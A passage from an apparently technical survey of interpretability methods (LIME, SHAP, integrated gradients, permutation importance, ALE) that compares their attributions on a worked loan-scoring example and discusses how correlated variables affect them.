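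One example applies these plots to a random forest that predicts house prices around Boston. On average, the age of the homes in an area made little difference to the predicted price, but the shifted curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices, and their slopes began to differ at an age of about 60. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested why, since predicted prices rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

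### Fitting a simple model nearby

ICE curves are less useful when a model has thousands of inputs, or inputs that people can't interpret. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model around one case with a simple model, usually a linear one with few variables.

LIME first describes the case in terms that a person can follow. For a text, these are the words it contains, even if the classifier works on long vectors of numbers. For an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model on each. It gives each copy $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original case $x$,

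$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where the width $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. Finally, it fits a linear model $g$ to the model's predictions $F(z)$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the simplified description of $z$. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ nonzero coefficients. They choose the variables with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen ones by ordinary weighted least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

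The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal the classifier's use of headers because the held-out messages had the same headers.

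For tabular data, the original implementation draws each variable's values independently, according to Amoukou and Brunel. Draws close to the case then get more weight. With independent draws, the best linear fit in the loan example has a coefficient of $1-q$ for income and $q$ for savings, where $q$ is the weighted share of self-employed applicants in A's neighbourhood.

If switching employment type counts as a distance of 1, then $q = 1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$. With a width of 0.5, almost all the weight is on employed applicants, and the coefficients are 0.98 and 0.02. They are 0.73 and 0.27 with a width of 1, and 0.56 and 0.44 with a width of 2. They approach A's gradient, 1 and 0, as the neighbourhood shrinks, and the slopes of the two PD curves, 1/2 and 1/2, as it grows. The coefficient for being employed moves from 0.2, the gap between A's income and savings, to 0 as the neighbourhood grows.

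LIME's answer for A therefore lies somewhere between a local and a global one, depending on the width, and the method does not determine the right width. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 20 variables describing 1,000 German credit applicants and computed LIME coefficients. When they halved the width, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. They also cite several studies in which repeated runs on the same prediction gave different results, because LIME draws the altered copies at random.

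Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not fit even a small neighbourhood, and that some behaviour can't be expressed in the chosen terms. For instance, no set of patches can explain why a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This would help in the loan example, where the linear model explains only half of the variance of the scores in the widest neighbourhood. But a good fit isn't enough to decide which width to use, since a linear model almost always fits a smooth model well in a tiny neighbourhood.

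### Dividing one prediction with Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the observation that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by a sum,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j z'_j,$$

where $z'_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They proposed SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which uses Shapley values as the amounts $\phi_j$. The value of a set of variables $S$ is the expected prediction once we know the case's values for those variables:

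$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

When no variables are known, this is the average prediction, and when all are known, it is the prediction for the case. If variables depend on each other, there is more than one way to average over the unknown ones. In the loan example the variables are independent, so all the ways give the same result.

If we know only A's income, the expected score is 0.4, because there is an even chance that the score equals the income. The expected score is 0.3 if we know only A's savings, and 0 if we know only that A is employed. It is 0.7 if we know income and savings, 0.8 if we know income and employment type, and 0 if we know savings and employment type. The table shows how much each variable adds to the expected score when we reveal A's values in each of the six possible orders.

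| Order in which the values become known | Income | Savings | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, employment type | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Income, employment type, savings | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Savings, income, employment type | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Savings, employment type, income | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Employment type, income, savings | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment type, savings, income | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
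| Average (SHAP value) | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The SHAP values add up to 0.8. The shortcut for global Shapley values also works here. For savings, it gives the pure effect of 0.3 minus half of 0.3.

Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only amounts with three properties. Local accuracy means that the amounts and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction. Missingness means that an absent variable gets an amount of zero. Consistency means that if a variable adds at least as much to every set of other variables in a second model as in the first, its amount is no smaller in the second. The pure and full effects at A total 0.7 and 0.9, so neither satisfies local accuracy.

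The proof takes the meaning of "absent" as given. Replacing unknown values with a fixed baseline gives a different value function, and the theorem then singles out a different set of numbers. The proof also doesn't show that a person needs these three properties. For example, an applicant deciding what to change about their finances doesn't need amounts that add up.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's intuitions. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise, and asked them to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where the profit depended only on the highest of their scores. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the men. People's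 answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the values from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares each input with a reference value. This is some evidence that people find the Shapley division fair in problems small enough to work out by hand, but much weaker evidence that they would understand the same numbers for a model with hundreds of variables.

### Computing SHAP values

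For most models, going through all $2^d$ sets of variables takes too much computation. One solution is to draw random orders of the variables, as SAGE does.

Kernel SHAP uses a regression instead. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and weights each set of $s$ present variables by

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

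The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the average prediction and the prediction for the case. In the loan example, the other six sets each get a weight of 1/3. Fitting three amounts to the values of those six sets by least squares, with the amounts required to total 0.8, again gives 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. The weights become very uneven with more variables. With 15 variables, a set with one present gets about 1,700 times the weight of a set with seven. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer model evaluations than random orders did, but the tests tracked only one variable's value in each of two decision trees.

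SHAP values are easier to compute for some models. If the model is linear and the variables are independent, the SHAP value of variable $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between $x_j$ and its average. If a lender scored everyone by the mean of income and savings, A's SHAP values would be 0.4 for income and 0.3 for savings, the same as the pure effects in the loan model. Deep SHAP approximates the values for neural networks by computing them for small components and passing them backwards through the layers.

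SHAP values can be calculated exactly for an ensemble of trees because its prediction is a sum over the trees. Its SHAP values are therefore sums over the trees too, and a shallow tree uses few variables. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, describe a model made of two small trees, one that splits on two variables and one that splits on three others. Treating the five variables together requires 31 averages over subsets of them, but treating each tree separately requires only 10. Hiabu and colleagues used this principle to write a program that calculates SHAP values exactly for xgboost models. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables that interact within a tree, so the program isn't practical for deep trees. TreeSHAP, an earlier algorithm for tree models, computes the version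 of the SHAP values that averages over unknown variables as if they were independent of the known ones.

### Integrated gradients for pixels and words

For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, going through even one order of the variables takes 10,000 runs of the network. Most of those runs would also be on images that are part original and part blank, unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which needs only the network's slopes. It moves from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way:

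$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

For the function that flattens out at 1, the path from 0 to 2 crosses the part where the function is still rising, so the input gets its full credit of 1. In general, the credits for all the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total credit within 5% of that difference. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

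To apply this to the loan model, we have to treat employment type as a number $e$, which is 1 for the employed and 0 for the self-employed. The score is then $e \cdot \text{income} + (1-e) \cdot \text{savings}$. The natural baseline is the average applicant, with an income and savings of 0 and $e = 1/2$. Along the path to A, the slope for income rises from 1/2 to 1 and averages 3/4, the slope for savings falls from 1/2 to 0 and averages 1/4, and the slope for $e$ averages 0.1. Multiplying these averages by the changes in income, savings and $e$, which are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, gives 0.6 for income, 0.15 for savings and 0.05 for $e$.

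These are exactly the SHAP values, because this formula contains no terms more complicated than products of two variables. For other formulas, the two methods often give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values split the output equally, because it stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

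The path also passes through inputs that can't occur. Replacing $e$ with $e^2$ in the loan formula doesn't change any real applicant's score, but it changes the integrated gradients for A to about 0.47, 0.25 and 0.08. The SHAP values stay the same because they use only employment types that exist.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, partly because they doubted the available tests. A common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls, but the prediction may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass credit backwards through a network, violate this axiom, whereas SHAP satisfies it, as *Four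 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Further axioms require that attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, that a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions, and that unused inputs get nothing. The only methods that satisfy all of these axioms add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Some averages over several paths also treat them equally, including Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

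The attributions depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for each word in a text. An input that equals its baseline gets no attribution, whatever the network does with it, so black pixels always get zero when the baseline is a black image. If A's baseline were an employed applicant with an income and savings of 0, the attributions would be 0.8, 0 and 0.

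In a network that grades eye damage from diabetes, the method concentrated the attributions on what seemed to be lesions in the retina, positive around the edges and negative inside. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, it linked "how many" to a numerical answer, as one would hope, but it also linked the name "Charles" to a yes or no answer. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This revealed a flaw in the network's design, which treated all atoms of the same type with the same bonds alike. The chemistry example is the most convincing because an inspection of the network confirmed the fault that the attributions had suggested, while the other two rest on whether the highlighted parts look sensible.

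### Should A's savings get any credit?

A is employed, so the model does not use A's savings, yet their SHAP value is 0.15. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a basic failure. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns models that split the input space into box-shaped regions and apply a separate linear formula in each, with independent variables. The loan model is of this kind, with one region for the employed and one for the self-employed. For a variable $l$ that plays no part in defining the regions, their result simplifies to

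$$\phi_l = \sum_k a_{l,k}\,\big(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\big)\,c_k,$$

where $a_{l,k}$ is the variable's coefficient in region $k$. The factor $c_k$ is the probability of being in region $k$ given the variables that come before $l$, averaged over all orders.

Savings has a coefficient of 1 in the self-employed region and 0 in the other. The probability that A is in the self-employed region is 1/2 before we know A's employment type and 0 afterwards. Employment type comes after savings in half of the orders, so $c_k$ is 1/4, and the SHAP value of savings is 0.6 times 1/4, or 0.15. This value comes entirely from the formula for the self-employed region, which the model doesn't apply to A.

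The theorem is correct, but it is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. It shows only that a variable can get credit at a point where the model doesn't use it, provided that the model uses it somewhere else. If the model uses a variable nowhere, every $a_{l,k}$ in the formula is 0, and so is the SHAP value. In the abstract, however, Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound method should give no importance to variables that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on variables that do, such as a variable with a zero coefficient in a linear model, and state that SHAP and LIME both violate this principle. The theorem does use the term "globally irrelevant" for the variables it covers, but the term means only that they don't define a boundary between regions. Savings is globally irrelevant in this sense, even though it determines the scores of half of all applicants.

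If LIME draws the variables independently and uses the weights above, it also gives a coefficient of zero, apart from random error, to any variable that the model doesn't use anywhere. An appendix to the paper plots nonzero LIME coefficients for two variables whose stated coefficients are zero in both regions. However, the text there describes only one of them as unused, so the stated coefficients may be a misprint.

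Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on a model that equals $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when it is positive, with all variables uniform between −1 and 1. They left out $x_6$ and checked whether the two variables in use had the two largest attributions. SHAP identified 41% of the variables in use and LIME 53%, compared with 50% for a global ranking. The SHAP figure is hard to reconcile with their theorem, whose formula gives a variable in use 3/4 of its value and an unused one 1/4. Ranking the variables by these amounts would identify about 80% of those in use. About a fifth would still be misidentified, so the objection holds, but exact SHAP values should do far better than the global ranking.

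The best reply is that SHAP values explain how the model's prediction differs from the one we would make if we knew nothing about the case, which is how Lundberg and Lee describe them. At that starting point the applicant's employment type is unknown, and learning that savings are 0.6 raises the expected score by 0.3. On this view, A scores above average partly because A had favorable values for both variables that might have counted.

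This answer is coherent, but few applicants would ask the question it answers. If A asks whether spending some savings would lower the score, the gradient, the ICE curve and the full effect all correctly show that it would not. A loan officer who read the 0.15 as "savings helped" might well advise A to keep them. We can also compare A only with other employed applicants. The SHAP values are then 0.8, 0 and 0, and the objection no longer applies.

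Amoukou and Brunel also point out that local contributions can be negative and cancel, so a variable that influences a prediction can have a value of zero. Hiabu and colleagues give an example with the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both variables have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the first variable's own term is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. The slope of the function in $x_1$ at that point is −0.4, so a small change in the variable would change the prediction. Whichever contrast is chosen, a zero like this does not reliably mean that the model didn't use the variable.

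| Measure at applicant A | Income | Savings | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | none |
| LIME, very narrow | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LIME, very wide | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pure effect | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| SHAP value | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Full effect | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first three rows of the table contain slopes and the last three contain amounts of score, so numbers are comparable only within each group.

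### From single predictions back to a global score

To rank the variables, analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases. They use absolute values because positive and negative values cancel in a plain average, which gives every variable zero. In the loan example, the SHAP value of income is 3/4 of income for the employed and 1/4 of income for the self-employed. The absolute value of income averages 1/2, so the mean absolute SHAP value of income is 3/8 in the first group, 1/8 in the second and 1/4 overall. By symmetry, savings also gets 1/4. The SHAP value of employment type is, up to sign, a quarter of the difference between income and savings, and its absolute value averages 1/6.

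The average doesn't show that income counts three times as much for one group as for the other. A model that scored everyone by the mean of income and savings would also give 1/4 to each variable, although it treats all applicants alike. Like the Sobol indices, the average doesn't use actual outcomes.

Hiabu and colleagues get both scopes from a single decomposition. They write the model as a sum of terms for single variables, pairs and larger sets, and define the terms so that averaging the model over any set of variables removes exactly the terms that involve them. For the loan model these are the ANOVA terms worked out earlier. A variable's PD curve is then its own term plus the constant, and its SHAP value at any case is

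$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \ne j} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1 \dots d}(x),$$

with each interaction divided equally among its variables. The terms contain more information than the SHAP values. A and a self-employed applicant with the same income have the same income term, 0.4, but their SHAP values for income are 0.6 and 0.2, and only the interaction term explains the difference.

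An analyst can also use the decomposition to compute a different global score, by adding up the absolute values of a variable's terms so that they can't cancel. In the loan example this gives 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 instead of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. It is better still to report the average size of each term separately, which shows that employment type acts only through interactions. Hiabu and colleagues did this for a model of bike rentals. Whether it was a working day had no effect by itself but interacted strongly with the hour, because working days brought more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. The SHAP values showed only that the same hour counted for more on some days than on others.

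The separate terms also make it possible to remove a variable from a finished model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour added one unit of pay, and men got 20 more units regardless of hours. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.8 units. Retraining it without sex as an input left the gap at 29.8, because hours were correlated with sex. Dropping every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units that came from working hours. On real census data, the same step reduced the gap in predictions from 0.13 to 0.05, while retraining reduced it to 0.07. In the simulation they knew that sex influenced hours and not the reverse, but they did not know the causal structure of the census data, so it is less clear what the remaining 0.05 represents.

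## What happens when variables are correlated

When variables are correlated, the same variable can look essential or useless depending on how a measure removes it. In the simulated salaries, retraining the model without sex left the pay gap unchanged because working hours carried much of the same information. This problem has not come up so far in the loan example because income and savings are independent there.

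### Four ways to remove a variable

A measure removes variables by replacing the model $F$ with a version $F_S$ that uses only the variables in a set $S$. Herbinger and colleagues define three ways to get $F_S$ from a trained model. A fourth way is to refit the model using only the variables in $S$.

| Removal | $F_S(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $F(x_S, b_{-S})$ | What does the model output if the other inputs take fixed values $b$? |
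| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[F(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | What does it output on average if we set the inputs in $S$ and draw the others without regard to them? |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | What output should we expect for a case if we have seen only the variables in $S$? |
| Refit | $\hat{F}^{(S)}(x_S)$, a new model trained on $S$ alone | What would we predict if we had never had the other variables? |

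Marginal removal samples the removed variables jointly, so they keep their correlations with each other but not with the variables in $S$. Conditional removal samples them only from cases that share the values $x_S$. If the variables are independent, the two methods are the same.

Conditional removal and refitting also agree if the model has the lowest possible expected squared error. Such a model predicts the expected outcome given all the variables. Averaging its predictions over the cases with $X_S = x_S$ gives the expected outcome given $X_S = x_S$, which is also what the best refitted model predicts.

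### A variable and its exact copy

Suppose a lender records every applicant's income twice, from a tax return ($x_1$) and from a payslip ($x_2$), and the two figures always match. Income is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and repayment equals income. The model predicts repayment by outputting $x_1$ and ignoring $x_2$, so it makes no errors.

Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error to 2/3, as shuffling income did for employed applicants in the loan example, while shuffling $x_2$ leaves the error unchanged. LOCO is 0 for both variables because a model refitted without one can use the other.

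Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.8. Under marginal removal, the value drawn for $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets the whole 0.8. Under conditional removal, knowing either variable is enough to determine the score, so whichever comes first in the order gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the orders, each gets 0.4.

| Measure | Removal | $x_1$ | Copy $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
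| Permutation importance | Marginal | 2/3 | 0 |
| LOCO | Refit | 0 | 0 |
| LOCI | Refit | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values at 0.8 | Marginal | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley values at 0.8 | Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the lender wants to know which data feed it must protect from faults, permutation importance gives the right answer, since random values in the tax figures would ruin the scores and random values in the payslip figures would do no harm. If the lender wants to stop collecting one of the figures, LOCO correctly shows that it can drop either. It can't drop both, because that would raise the error by 1/3, and single-variable LOCO scores don't measure this joint effect. For this reason, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, recommend removing correlated variables jointly as well as singly.

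For a researcher who wants to know which figures carry information about repayment, LOCI and the conditional Shapley values correctly treat the two alike. The Shapley values can mislead, though, because they shrink as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the income, each would get 0.08, and one very informative quantity would look like ten weak ones.

Because every possible applicant's two incomes are equal, the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ all give the same scores, and the lender cannot use data to choose among them. The conditional Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.4 for all four formulas. But for $10x_1 - 9x_2$, the marginal Shapley values are 8 and −7.2, and the permutation importances are about 67 and 54, although the variance of the scores is only 1/3. These marginal values and permutation importances describe the formula correctly, but they depend entirely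 on how it scores applicants whose two incomes differ, and no such applicants exist.

### Predictions for cases that cannot occur

Hooker and Mentch's case against marginal removal has three premises:

1. Shuffling one of several dependent variables creates combinations that do not occur in the data.
2. A flexible model's output for such combinations depends on how its learning method fills empty regions, and hardly at all on evidence.
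3. An explanation should not rest on such outputs.

Nobody disputes that permuting correlated variables can produce unrealistic combinations of inputs. In Hooker and Mentch's example, measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses sex requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The same objection applies to PD curves, the far ends of ICE curves and marginal SHAP values.

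To test what flexible models do there, they simulated an outcome from ten variables, each uniform between 0 and 1, with coefficients of 1 for the first five and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. They fitted random forests, neural networks and linear regressions to 2,000 cases and repeated this 50 times. When the correlation was zero, permutation importance ranked the variables correctly for all three kinds of model. When it was 0.9, the rankings for the forests and networks put $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three other variables with the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The rankings for the linear regressions were still correct. More data eliminated the problem when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

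A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no influence on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The data lay along a diagonal band, leaving two corners of the square formed by $x_1$ and $x_2$ empty. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same box as the new case, and a box that reaches into an empty corner must extend from one end of the band or the other. Some trees therefore predicted a high value there and others a low one, so the forest responded to $x_2$. The neural networks failed differently, with predictions in the corners that varied widely from one training run to the next.

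This is good evidence that the scores are misleading about the process behind the data. But a positive score for $x_2$ correctly describes the forest, which does respond to $x_2$ in the corners. Whether that matters depends on whether anyone will use the forest on inputs there.

### Credit for variables the model does not use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case against conditional removal, which also has three premises:

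1. If a model's formula does not contain a variable, changing that input cannot change the output.
2. A variable that cannot change the output should get an attribution of zero.
3. Conditional Shapley values can give it something else.

Their demonstration is a binary version of the copy example. The average output is 1/2, so when both variables are 1, the output is 1/2 above average, and the copy is assigned half of that difference. They credit Sundararajan and Najmi with noticing the problem first. The Shapley value assigns zero to any variable that never changes the value function, but that rule doesn't help here, because under conditional removal the copy changes the value function even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

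Janzing and colleagues answer the concern about impossible cases by distinguishing an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Someone can enter "male" and "pregnant" together even though no applicant could be both. The entered values cause the output, regardless of how the real characteristics affect one another. If we set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as usual, the average output is exactly the marginal average. On this view, marginal removal is the correct definition, whereas Lundberg and Lee had treated it as a convenient approximation.

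The experiments add less support than the argument does. They used linear models and took the coefficient times the variable's distance from its mean as the true attribution. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the finding that marginal values were closer to it than conditional ones shows only how far the conditional values depart from the marginal ones. It does not show that the conditional values are wrong.

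The copy example shows why neither side can adopt the other's requirement while keeping its own. If an attribution must ignore impossible cases, the formulas $x_1$ and $x_2$ must get the same attributions, because they agree on every possible applicant. If unused variables must also get zero, then $x_2$ gets zero because the first formula doesn't use it, and $x_1$ gets zero because the second doesn't. But the attributions must also add up to 0.8, so no method can meet all three requirements.

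When variables are correlated, explaining the model, in Chen and colleagues' sense, requires counting cases that can't occur, while explaining the data requires allowing credit for variables the model doesn't use.

Neither kind of score is safe for every audit, even when chosen to suit the purpose. LOCO can be near zero for a forbidden variable that the model uses if a permitted variable is a close substitute, and a conditional Shapley value above zero doesn't show that the model uses the forbidden variable. To establish use, an auditor has to change that variable's value and see whether the model's output changes.

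Conditional Shapley values can also be slow to estimate. In Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, estimating the quantities behind them took six hours on a laptop. The regression that shares credit among correlated genes took seconds to fit and recovered the relevant genes about as well.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which setting a variable also changes whatever that variable causes in the world. How much credit the copy gets then depends on why the two figures match. If both come from a common source, setting the payslip figure doesn't change the tax figure, and $x_1$ gets all the credit, as under marginal removal. If the tax figure is filled in from the payslip, setting the payslip figure changes both, and each gets half. The distinction is sensible, but it requires causal knowledge that the data alone often can't supply.

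### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation importance shuffles a variable only among cases with similar values of the other variables, without retraining the model. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) motivates the method with hospital data. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Ordinary shuffling breaks both a variable's link with the outcome and its links with the other variables, so a high score can come from either. Shuffling among similarly ill patients breaks only the link between complications and death that remains once severity is known.

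Exact matches are rare when variables are continuous, so Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own splits to form the groups:

1. For each tree, measure its accuracy on the cases left out of its training.
2. Take every cutpoint the tree uses for the variables to be held fixed, and extend each one across the whole input space to form a grid.
3. Shuffle the variable of interest within each cell of the grid and measure the accuracy again.
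4. Average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

Strobl and colleagues tested this on twelve variables, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overstated those four. With conditional shuffling, $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored almost the same as $x_5$ and $x_6$, which were uncorrelated and had coefficients of the same size. They count this as a success, although correlated variables with small or zero coefficients still scored somewhat too high.

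But full conditioning would give unequal scores. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model, a variable's conditional importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times the variance it has left once the others are known. In this simulation $x_1$ keeps only about 13% of its variance, so its score should be about 13% of that of $x_5$. The grid was evidently too coarse to remove most of the dependence. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports a simulation with larger trees, and so probably finer grids, in which uncorrelated variables scored higher than equally influential correlated ones. The paper treats this as a distortion, but the theory predicts a difference in this direction.

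Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, accept that the method lies on a scale between marginal and conditional importance, and they let the analyst adjust its threshold to move the scores toward either end. An analyst who reports such a score should therefore report the threshold too.

Retraining the model avoids the grid. Hooker and Mentch also consider shuffling a variable in the training data and then fitting a new model. This keeps the number of columns the same, so it avoids the change in a forest's default settings that earlier produced a tiny p-value for a useless variable. In data on hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low under this measure, presumably because the new model could use other variables instead.

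### Effect curves from small steps

PD curves also rely on predictions for impossible cases. Averaging the model's predictions over only the cases whose income is near a given value avoids this problem, but it mixes the effect of income with the effects of correlated variables. If savings rise with income, the resulting curve rises with income even when the model uses only savings.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For a numeric variable $j$, the steps are:

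1. Divide the variable's range into intervals that contain about equally many cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with the variable at the upper edge and at the lower edge, keeping the case's other values, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

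In symbols,

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(z)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x^{(i)}_j \in I_k} \big[F(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - F(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j})\big] - c,$$

where interval $I_k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ cases, $k(z)$ is the interval that contains $z$, and $c$ is the centring constant.

Each case moves only to the edges of its own interval, so the model predicts only near real cases. Taking differences also removes the effects of other variables. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same at both edges and cancels. In the loan example, the difference for income is the full width of the interval for the employed and zero for the self-employed, so the ALE curve has a slope of about one half, like the PD curve. The two curves agree because the variables in that example are independent.

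Apley compared PD and ALE curves on 200 cases in which $x_2$ was nearly equal to $x_1$ and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$. With a regression tree of 100 end nodes, the PD curve was far too high at low values of $x_1$, because it included the tree's predictions for cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, and the data contained no such cases. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$. With neural networks fitted to 50 fresh data sets, the ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the PD curves were useless. ALE also needs only two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while a PD curve with 50 points needs 50 per case.

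ALE gives slopes of 1 and 0 for the model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores its copy, and would give 10 and −9 for $10x_1 - 9x_2$. It doesn't satisfy both sides of the dispute when the copy is exact, because even the smallest change to one variable alone produces an applicant who can't exist. ALE needs the data to have some spread around the line where the two variables are equal.

ALE curves are also hard to interpret when correlated variables interact. If the model is $x_1x_2$ and the two variables are positively correlated, the PD curve for $x_1$ is flat, but the ALE curve is U-shaped because $x_2$ tends to have the same sign as $x_1$. Apley doubts that either curve means much without a plot of the interaction.

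### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional measures require the distribution of some variables given others, which analysts rarely know. Chen and colleagues list several ways to estimate it. An analyst can use only the recorded cases that match the given values exactly, but there may be none. Weighting cases by similarity helps when there are few variables, but with many, hardly any case is close to another. Assuming a multivariate normal distribution makes the calculation tractable, but the assumption may be wrong. A neural network can be trained to generate the missing values, but its errors then affect the explanation. Estimation is harder for Shapley values because they need a conditional distribution for every subset of variables.

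Permutation importance needs only the distribution of one variable given all the others. A common shortcut is to predict the variable from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that this can still produce values outside the data. They first convert each variable's ranks to a normal distribution, then shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted variables are jointly normal, a condition known as a Gaussian copula.

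The condition matters, for example, when $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2$ is its absolute value. The expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is then zero, so the errors in predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$ are the values of $x_1$ themselves. Shuffling those errors is the same as shuffling $x_1$ freely.

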